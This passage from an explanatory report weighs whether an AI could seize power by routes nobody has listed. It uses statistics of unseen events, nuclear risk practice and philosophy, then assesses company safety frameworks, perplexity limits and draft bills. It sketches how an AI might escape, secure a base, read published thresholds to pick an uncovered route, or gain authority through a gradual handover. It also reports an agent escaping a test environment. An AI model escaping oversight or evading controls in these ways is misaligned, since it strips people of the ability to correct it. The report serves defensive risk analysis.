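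A catalogue of ten vivid takeover stories could therefore raise a reader's estimate even if the reader learned nothing new. Skeptics can lower the estimate in the same way. According to Tversky and Koehler, people judge an event less likely when somebody spells out the alternatives, so a long list of ways that people might stop an AI would make takeover seem less likely.

Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at the same level of detail. For takeover, that would mean describing the ways an attempt could fail as fully as the ways it could succeed, and checking that the probabilities add up to 100%. This removes some of the distortion, but it doesn't show how many routes are missing from both lists.

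### Estimating the unseen from the rarely seen

Statisticians can estimate how much a list leaves out if they have a record of repeated observations. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good invented the method during the Second World War while breaking the German navy's Enigma codes, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*. It treats things seen only once as evidence about things not yet seen, as *The Statistical Compass* (2026) explains.

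The *Good-Turing estimate* says that the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is about

(number of kinds seen exactly once) ÷ (number of observations)

Suppose engineers run 1,000 tests on a machine, each test reveals one fault, and 12 kinds of fault appear exactly once. The chance that the next test will reveal a new kind is about 12 ÷ 1,000, or 1.2%.

To see why, suppose the engineers set aside one of the 1,000 tests at random. Its fault would be new to them only if none of the other 999 tests had shown it, which is true of 12 tests. The chance of a new fault is therefore 12 in 1,000, and it should be roughly the same for the next test.

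A related formula estimates how many kinds are still missing by squaring the number seen once and dividing by twice the number seen exactly twice. If six kinds of fault had appeared twice, the estimate would be 12² ÷ (2 × 6) = 12 undiscovered kinds. This is best read as a minimum, because some kinds may be so rare that the sample gives no evidence of them.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies these methods to *fuzzing*, in which a program feeds software millions of random inputs to find bugs. Böhme treats each path an input can take through the software as a species, and the fuzzer as an ecologist collecting insects in a rainforest.

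His main example was a week of fuzzing on a widely used program for reading images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had found 447 paths exactly once, so the next input had about a 7 in a million chance of finding a new one. After 24 hours the chance had fallen below one in a million. The fuzzer had found no security flaw by then, and since a new flaw would lie on a new path, the chance that the next input would reveal one was also below one in a million. That bound is more useful than saying that the testers have found nothing so far.

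The method can still mislead. Just before the six-hour mark, the number of paths seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000. Then the fuzzer reached a new area, and by the end of the week it had found 5,392. The estimates recovered over the next 12 hours, but anyone who had relied on them just before the jump would have thought the search was nearly finished.

### What goes wrong when the searcher learns

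The surprise happened because this fuzzer learns. When an input finds something new, the fuzzer keeps that input and tries variations on it, which makes further discoveries more likely. The Good-Turing estimate assumes the chance of finding each kind stays the same. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the standard estimates substantially understate the risk for such fuzzers, and that an engineer who trusted them might stop far too early. Böhme says the method does not apply at all to tools designed to find something new with every input.

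An AI looking for a way past human defences would be more like these tools than like a random fuzzer. It would have a reason to prefer methods defenders have never seen, so even a good record of past attacks would probably understate the chance of a new one.

The estimate can also be too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give a hypothetical example in which, after 99 runs of a program, four pieces of code have been reached exactly once, so the estimate is about 4%. The hundredth run enters a long section that no run had visited, and the number of pieces seen once jumps to 1,021. The formula now gives 1,021 ÷ 100, or a "probability" of 1,021%. Their improved method counts the runs that found something rare, instead of the pieces themselves, and gives 3%. In tests on real software, its typical error was a fifth as large as the original formula's.

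A proponent can make the same mistake with routes. Someone who imagines an AI that has secured a base may think of a hundred new ways for it to attack, but they all depend on it first securing the base. Counting them as a hundred separate routes would greatly exaggerate how much the list had missed.

The larger difficulty is that no AI has ever taken over, so there are no observations and the formula would divide zero by zero.

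Other samples are available, but they measure other things. Suppose a researcher asked 200 specialists to name the most likely route to takeover, and 30 of them gave an answer that nobody else gave. The chance that the next specialist would name a new route would then be about 30 in 200, or 15%. A figure near zero would suggest that human specialists had run out of ideas, but it would not show that an AI had. The survey also would not show that any of the 30 unusual routes would work.

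### How nuclear engineers handle what they left out

Engineers who assess nuclear power stations also worry about accidents they have failed to imagine. In a *probabilistic risk assessment*, analysts list the events that could start an accident, trace how each could develop, and estimate the probabilities. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission distinguishes uncertainty about the numbers and uncertainty about the model from *completeness uncertainty*, which concerns what the model omits. In a draft of the commission's guidance, these omissions include both phenomena that nobody has recognised and known factors that have no agreed method of analysis.

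This concern came up earlier in nuclear safety. In 1975 a very expensive government study estimated the probability of a reactor meltdown. Reviewers later wrote that they were "certain that the error bands are understated" but could not say by how much. Also in 1975, a single fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran close together. Slovic and colleagues cite the fire as a case where systems designed to be independent failed together.

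The regulator does not try to calculate the chance of the unimagined accident. It uses several methods that do not need that figure:

- Plants monitor their equipment, report what they learn and correct problems, as the NRC guidance recommends.
- Analysts can set a limit on a risk that the model leaves out. Earlier NRC guidance calls this a *bounding analysis*. For example, if a plant could still shut down safely after losing everything in one room, it doesn't matter how the room might catch fire.
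- Since 1995, NRC policy has been that probability estimates should support *defence in depth*, the use of several layers of protection, and not replace it. A strong containment building holds in radioactive material whatever caused the leak.

RAND's study of nuclear war was a bounding analysis. It assumed the AI had every warhead in the world, however it got them, so the result also covers launch plans nobody has thought of. Monitoring and correction are harder to apply to AI takeover. They work in the nuclear industry because most faults are small and people can repair the plant afterwards, but a takeover is by definition irreversible, so an AI company would have to learn everything it needed from lesser incidents.

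Engineers can sometimes estimate risk by counting failures instead of listing their possible causes. According to Slovic and colleagues, about one new dam in 300 fails when its reservoir is first filled, and that figure includes every cause, foreseen or not. A similar record for AI would settle much of the argument about unlisted routes, but compiling one would take hundreds of cases.

### Theories that nobody had thought of

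Philosophers of science discuss a similar problem. Scientists often defend a theory by ruling out its rivals, but that works only if the true theory is among those they considered. In his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*, the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted their evidence equally well and that later scientists accepted. He calls this the problem of *unconceived alternatives*.

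One of Stanford's main examples is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity. Darwin supposed that each part of a parent's body throws off tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive cells and shape the same part of the child. In Stanford's account, it never occurred to Darwin that parent and child might be alike because both had developed from the same inherited material, although the evidence of the time did not rule this out.

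A skeptic who rules out every listed route and concludes that takeover would fail is also reasoning by elimination, so Stanford's record is a warning, though a fairly weak one. Stanford picked cases in which a better theory eventually turned up, and a history of questions that scientists answered correctly the first time would look very different. His critics add that far more scientists are searching now, and more systematically. Also, unlike an unconceived theory, which only has to be true, an unconceived route has to work against people who are trying to stop it.

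The argument applies to proponents as well. Those who say that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence are relying on a list of known methods, and there may be other methods, as well as defences, that nobody has thought of. Attackers have an advantage because they can choose a route after seeing the defences, while a defence thought of too late is useless. This is a reason to give unlisted routes more weight than unlisted defences, but not a reason to ignore unlisted defences.

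### Can anyone refute "it would find another way"?

Skeptics complain that the appeal to unlisted routes can survive any rebuttal, and that a claim nothing could refute is empty. The philosopher Antony Flew made this charge against religious belief in a 1950 paper, "Theology and Falsification". He told a story, adapted from John Wisdom, about two explorers who find a clearing with flowers and weeds. One says a gardener must tend it. They keep watch but see nobody, so the believer says the gardener is invisible. They put up an electric fence and patrol with bloodhounds but still find nothing, so the believer says the gardener also cannot be touched and has no scent. The other explorer asks how this gardener differs from no gardener at all.

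The explorer kept changing his description of the gardener, and whether a proponent is doing the same depends on what changes after each rebuttal. A proponent who said from the beginning that an AI would use some route or other has not changed that claim by giving up the pandemic route. But suppose a skeptic points out that the AI would need factories, and the proponent replies that it would invent a way to do without them. The skeptic says this would take years of experiments, and the proponent answers that the AI could simulate them all. Each reply gives the AI a new power, and by the end nobody could say what it would be unable to do.

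Some claims that cannot be tested now can be tested later. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) compares the dispute over artificial superintelligence (ASI) to climate science in the early twentieth century, when Arrhenius and Ångström reached opposite conclusions about carbon dioxide because they trusted different simple models. Satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s. Nielsen takes the risk seriously, but says that neither he nor an acquaintance who disagrees can prove his intuition, because the question is too far from the existing evidence. The comparison favours patience, but for decades patience would not have helped anyone who had to choose between the two scientists.

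### Ten leaky buckets

Flew also objected to the idea that several failed arguments for God's existence could succeed together. In *God and Philosophy* (1966), he wrote that if one leaky bucket will not hold water, there is no reason to think that ten will. A skeptic might say the same about ten flawed takeover routes.

The philosopher Richard Swinburne answered in *The Existence of God* (1979) that ten leaky buckets can hold water if you fit them together so that the solid part of one covers the hole in another. He meant that arguments too weak to prove something on their own may together make it probable.

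Flew is right about arguments that have no force, and Swinburne is right about arguments that are weak but independent. Suppose a claim has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true, and there are ten independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false. Each piece doubles the odds, so together they multiply them by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the chance rises to about 51%. If all ten restate the same piece of evidence, the odds only double, and the chance is about 0.2%. If none of them has any force, the chance stays at 0.1%.

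Even routes that skeptics have rebutted leave some risk, because a rebuttal may be wrong. Suppose skeptics have rebutted ten routes, each rebuttal has an independent 5% chance of being mistaken, and a route with a mistaken rebuttal has a 10% chance of working. Each route then has a 0.5% chance of working, and the chance that at least one works is 4.9%. If all ten rebuttals depend on the same assumption, so that they are all right or all wrong, that chance is 3.3%. Neither figure is negligible for a catastrophe, even though the skeptics are probably right about every route.

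The risk left over after each rebuttal comes from known routes, which people can examine. An unlisted route adds nothing to the total until somebody gives a reason to think it exists.

### Routes that people keep to themselves

Some proponents say they know of further routes but will not describe them, in case somebody uses them. Nuclear weapons provide a precedent. Nielsen recounts that Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, told the writer John McPhee he knew of a bomb design "so simple that I just don't want to describe it". McPhee published the remark in 1974, and it prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs of their own.

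Taylor's caution was reasonable, and the episode suggests that he should have said even less, since knowing that a simple design exists gives others a reason to look for it. But even a real and dangerous secret can be only one step in a route. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built a bomb from these designs, perhaps because the nuclear material is so hard to get.

People who cannot see the secret have to treat the claim as testimony. Suppose half of the specialists who had found a workable route would say they had one, and a quarter of those who had not would mistakenly say the same. Hearing the claim should then double the odds that the specialist has a workable route, which would raise a 5% probability to about 9.5%. Taylor's word was stronger evidence than this because he had designed bombs that worked, and nobody has a comparable record with takeovers.

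People can also discuss a dangerous idea without spreading the details needed to carry it out. In 2024 a group of scientists, including some who had been working toward mirror bacteria, gave up the work and warned in *Science* that such organisms might be catastrophic. They explained why without giving instructions for making them. Proponents could likewise describe a takeover route in outline, or show the details to independent specialists who would publish only their verdict.

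Besides helping attackers, publicity can make an unlikely hazard seem more likely, whatever the evidence. In the 1970s, researchers who had raised the remote dangers of combining DNA from different organisms soon regretted it. According to an account that Slovic and colleagues quote, the scariest scenarios got the most publicity, and the public forgot that they were hypothetical.

A proponent has good reason to withhold the recipe for a weapon, because publishing it would be dangerous. But nobody becomes more dangerous by reading how an AI might pay for its servers, or how officials might gradually give it authority until they could not take it back, so danger does not excuse vagueness about steps like these.

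### Telling a fair appeal from an empty one

The claim that AIs could take over by routes nobody has listed needs evidence of their ability that doesn't come from the list. People trust a chess program to win because of its past results, and the equivalent here would be a record of AIs getting past obstacles in ways that the people who set up the obstacles hadn't foreseen. A long list of imagined routes doesn't count, since it may reflect only the imagination of the people who wrote it.

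The appeal to unknown routes also has to keep the AI's abilities fixed. Proponents can first say roughly what the AI can do, how much computing power it has, and how long it has to prepare. "It would find another way" then means another way within those limits. If a skeptic shows that every such route needs a step that people can block, the proponent has to find a fault in that argument or concede.

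An honest estimate should also change after a rebuttal, by an amount that depends on why the route failed, as in the earlier sums. Someone whose estimate never changes is not using the rebuttals as evidence. Similarly, a skeptic is ignoring evidence if their estimate stays the same after an AI does something they had called impossible.

Finally, the appeal to unknown routes should lead to predictions that could fail, and whether a prediction can fail depends on its wording. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI could take over the internet within six to twelve months. If nothing has happened by September 2027, he could say that AI was able to do it but nobody let it try.

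A controlled trial would be harder to explain away. Security specialists could build a realistic network, list every way they can think of to break into it, and seal the list. They could then have AI systems attack the network and measure what share of the successful break-ins used an unlisted method. If that share stayed near zero as the AIs became more capable, unlisted routes would deserve less weight, at least in computing, and if it rose, they would deserve more. The attempts would also be a proper sample, so the specialists could apply the Good-Turing estimate to the methods that appeared only once. The estimate would probably be too low, because an AI that learns from its attempts would bias it in the same way as a fuzzer that learns.

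## How do AI safety frameworks deal with routes that are not on their lists?

The AI companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that lists the dangers they test their models for. The tests might all miss a takeover route that involved none of those dangers.

### Threat areas, thresholds and safeguards

A typical framework starts with a threat area, such as biological weapons. The company then sets a *capability threshold*, a description of the abilities that would make a model a serious threat in that area, and decides which safeguards a model needs once it reaches the threshold. For example, the threshold might be the ability to guide a biology student through making a known pathogen. If a new model passes tests of that ability, the company has to add filters and protect the model's weights better before releasing it.

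Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. It adds that such frameworks have been a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic substantially rewrote its policy in February 2026. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) begins with recommendations for the whole industry and has a long section on Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the danger from its own models, and on outside review of those reports.

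| Company | Threat areas | Main safeguards and checks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by an AI; automated research | Risk Reports, with outside review |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Tighter security, and barriers to misuse |
| Google DeepMind | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment, now one area | Plans to reduce each risk, and internal approval before wide release |

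OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds in each area, High and Critical. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing to release, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI had 16 months under the framework to prepare for this. But according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the company had not specified in 2025 what it would do about a model at the Critical level. The same post objects that only the cyber area triggers safeguards against misalignment. A model could therefore be dangerously good at biology without OpenAI having to guard against the model's own goals.

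### How a danger gets onto the list

OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria, which The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* summarises as plausible, measurable, severe, novel and irreversible. Requiring dangers to be measurable is reasonable, because a threshold that nobody can measure would never trigger a safeguard. But this requirement also excludes every unlisted route, because a danger can't be measured until someone has described it.

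OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* describes Research Categories for threats that the company is still studying, such as an AI that copies itself and survives without help, or one that undermines its own safeguards. An AI would need these abilities early in a seizure of power, to escape and secure a base, but the framework sets no thresholds for them that would trigger safeguards. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

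Companies also disagree about which dangers to include. OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, tracked persuasion. The 2025 version dropped it, and OpenAI now deals with persuasion through its usage rules. Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its own list. The experiments of 2026, in which AI out-persuaded champion debaters, suggest that Google DeepMind made the better decision. More importantly, two well-informed companies reached opposite conclusions about a well-known danger, so there is little reason to think that either list is complete for dangers that are harder to imagine.

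Companies can at least add new dangers to their lists. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, found provisions for updates in 12 company policies but conditions for halting development in only eight. Google DeepMind has revised its framework three times since May 2024, most recently adding a new kind of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the addition but objects that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders. A company that writes, applies and edits its own list may be slow to add a danger that would delay its next model.

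### Has anyone found all the hazards?

Safety engineers faced this problem long before AI. In industries such as offshore oil, operators must write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' rules, reports that Google DeepMind now requires an internal body to approve a safety case before the company releases a model widely.

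In the simplest safety case, engineers list the hazards and show that they have made each one unlikely enough. Even if they do this well for every hazard on the list, the case doesn't show that the system is safe if the list leaves out a serious one. Chemical engineers therefore search for hazards systematically, taking each pipe and tank in a design and asking what would happen if there were no flow, too much flow, or flow in the wrong direction. This works well because a chemical plant has a fixed number of pipes and tanks to check. There is no comparable fixed list of what an AI could do if it can write programs, talk to people and buy things.

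Safety cases can fail even for physical machines if people do them badly. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had finished a safety case for the Nimrod a year or so earlier. The official review, by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case had "missed the key dangers", partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year record must be safe. An AI company might make the same mistake about a model whose predecessors had caused no disaster.

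An incomplete list can leave out much of the risk. Suppose a company's risk report covers five pathways to catastrophe and shows that each has at most a 0.1% chance of happening, for a total of at most 0.5%. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the report has missed an important pathway, and that a missed pathway would have a 5% chance of leading to catastrophe. That adds 0.5%, bringing the total to about 1%. If the company then makes the five known pathways ten times safer, the total falls only to 0.55%. Almost all the remaining risk now comes from what the report left out, so further work on the five would reduce it very little.

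An outside reviewer who checks only the pathways on a company's list will miss any that the company missed. Reviewers could avoid this by writing their own list before reading the company's. The overlap between the two lists would also give a rough estimate of how many pathways both had missed. Ecologists use the same method to count fish, by marking and releasing one catch and seeing what share of a second catch has marks.

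Suppose the company lists ten pathways, the reviewer lists eight, and six appear on both lists. The reviewer found six of the company's ten, or 60%. If the reviewer found the same share of all pathways, the total is about 13 (8 ÷ 0.6). The two lists contain 12 between them, so about one is missing. If only four appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 20 and the lists would contain 14, so about six would be missing. But the method assumes that the two searches are independent. People who have read the same papers will tend to list the same pathways, which makes the estimate too low, and both may miss pathways that an AI would think of.

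A company can also write a safety case without listing hazards, by arguing that its model is too weak to cause a catastrophe by any means, for example because it fails at tasks much easier than any step in a takeover. This argument covers unlisted routes as well as listed ones, and it was a good one for the chatbots of 2023, but it becomes less convincing as models improve. The company then has to argue either that a capable model would not try to take over, which nobody can yet check reliably, or that each known route would fail. Companies are therefore likely to rely most on lists when their models are good enough to find unlisted routes.

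### A list written into law

A list's omissions matter more if lawmakers turn it into a legal limit on what governments may do. In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the bill, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model evading its developer's control.

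The item about evading control is much broader than the other two, because it covers an AI that escapes and then uses a weapon nobody has thought of. Under this draft, the government could probably act against many forms of seizure but could do little about a handover, in which the AI never evades anyone's control and no single step puts 50 people in imminent danger.

A list like this also protects companies from officials who might block a product for political reasons, and it lets everyone know the rules in advance. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the bill's drawbacks outweigh these benefits, because it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Anthropic's spokesperson defended the bill as a set of sensible policies that the company had advocated since June.

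### Limiting how capable AI may become

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits that do not depend on naming routes. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that AI companies should agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. They reason that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

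OpenAI's proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI can get target the AI's general ability, the common cause of many routes, so they should reduce the risk from routes that nobody has described. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

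OpenAI does suggest a yardstick, called *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads a passage and, at each point, gives a probability to every possible next word (or part of a word). If it gave the words that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n)

A model that gave the right word a probability of 1/4 every time would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. Researchers often use its logarithm, called the *pretraining loss* because they measure it after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A second stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for solving problems and completing tasks.

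Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports his comparison of four OpenAI models, which uses an index that combines many tests of ability into one score.

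| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models predict text about equally well. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also worries that such a limit would push companies toward heavier reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

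A company could also cheat. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It would give every word containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite, although it could be extremely capable. In a subtler version, a model with a perplexity of 4 could learn to give one word in every hundred a probability of one in a billion. Its perplexity would rise to about 4.9, so it would look weaker than it was. Auditors would have to inspect the training data and methods to catch this.

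Larsen and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing. They consider it harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because it at least involves a definite number. They mainly worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods during the pause and then use them all at once when the limit was relaxed.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much such a limit would slow progress. Among reasoning models with published weights, those with the same perplexity improved about 52% as fast as the best models did. If the most advanced companies followed the same pattern, a year's progress would take about 23 months. Ivanov is not sure they would, since the companies would put more effort into everything the limit did not cover.

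### What each yardstick leaves out

Kaplan would prefer to combine several measures, including a capability score taken after all training and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. This would catch models like o3. But a capability score averages results on particular tests, so it also depends on a list, in this case a list of abilities. A model with a dangerous ability that none of the tests measured could stay under the limit. Perplexity avoids this problem because predicting text draws on almost every kind of knowledge, but it doesn't measure what the model learns after pretraining.

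Thresholds based on computing power have also become less reliable because some of the most advanced models now fall below them. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Anthropic disclosed in December that it had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some of the most advanced, with fewer than that. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR researcher who thinks perplexity is a much better guide than computing power alone, because companies have learned to get more from the same computers.

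| Measure | How it covers unlisted routes | What could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on perplexity | Holds back general knowledge | Gains from reinforcement learning |
| Limit on a capability score | Holds back tested abilities of all kinds | An ability that no test measures |
| Limit on computing power | Slows every kind of progress | More efficient training |
| Delay before using a new model for AI research | Gives people time to notice problems | Problems that take longer to appear |
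| Reporting of incidents | Reveals methods nobody predicted | A first incident that is already a catastrophe |

Amodei proposed the delay. Incident reporting is more familiar and has already had an effect. Constantin reports that in September an AI agent got out of a closed test environment, and OpenAI responded by suspending work on its strongest models. An event like that can prompt action even if no one had set a threshold for it.

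A limit on how clever one model may be would not restrict how many copies of it run. Karnofsky's scenario of 300 million AI copies assumes only human-level ability, so it could happen under a limit set above human level. A handover of power might require even less ability, since the AI in AI 2027 could win officials' trust with the skills of an ordinary lobbyist.

Loosening a limit also brings back the problem of lists. While a limit holds, it protects people even against routes they have not imagined. The decision to raise it depends on a safety case, and there are the same doubts about what that case leaves out. Under OpenAI's second principle, a company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing a threshold, and someone would have to ask which dangers those safeguards were sufficient against.

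### The SAFE AI Act

Any company can also ignore a voluntary limit. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill from two Democrats and a Republican in the US House of Representatives, would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, impose a mandatory one. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the center could require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". The center could also limit what goes into developing a model and require a specified level of "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

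These powers do not depend on a particular route to takeover. An official would not have to show that a model could make a pathogen, only that its abilities were growing faster than the rules allowed. The draft lets the body decide how to measure growth, so the body would face the same difficulties as OpenAI and Anthropic, but it could change the measure when companies found a way round it. The bill would also place government evaluators inside the companies, which would make the measure harder to game.

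The bill combines these limits with more traditional rules. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from her office, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. A sudden attack would meet that description better than a handover, which is dangerous partly because it never seems urgent. Most of the bill's other measures would take effect after 18 months, by which time companies could have trained several new generations of models.

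### Why keep the lists?

Despite their gaps, lists do some things that general limits cannot. A company can test for a named danger, specialists can argue about whether the test is any good, and a regulator can tell whether the company ran it. Lists also give a company more definite work than "be safe against everything" does, such as building better filters for questions about pathogens. When someone finds a gap, as Google DeepMind did with manipulation, the company can add the missing danger and keep the rest of the list.

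A list can cover routes that nobody has described if its items are steps that many routes may require, such as hacking or escaping from a company's servers. An AI planning to use an unheard-of weapon would probably still have to escape before it could build it. Ranum's complaint about enumerating badness applies most strongly to a list of weapons, because an attacker can choose one that isn't listed. The frameworks would cover more unlisted routes if OpenAI's Research Categories on self-copying and undermining safeguards had thresholds like those for biology.

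Relying only on lists also makes companies less likely to notice other dangers, because they choose their tests, staff and safeguards to match the listed ones. People may also think a model that passes every test is safer than the tests can show, much as the students with short fault trees gave too little weight to the causes left off the trees. If an AI wants to avoid published thresholds, it can read them and choose a route they don't cover.

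Handover is the hardest route for these measures to address, because the danger lies in what people let the AI do. A model might satisfy every threshold and limit and still end up making decisions that officials no longer know how to take back. The closest safeguard among these measures is the SAFE draft's requirement for human oversight, but it applies to the companies that develop AI. A ministry or army that gradually stopped checking its AI's advice would need to be covered by a separate rule.
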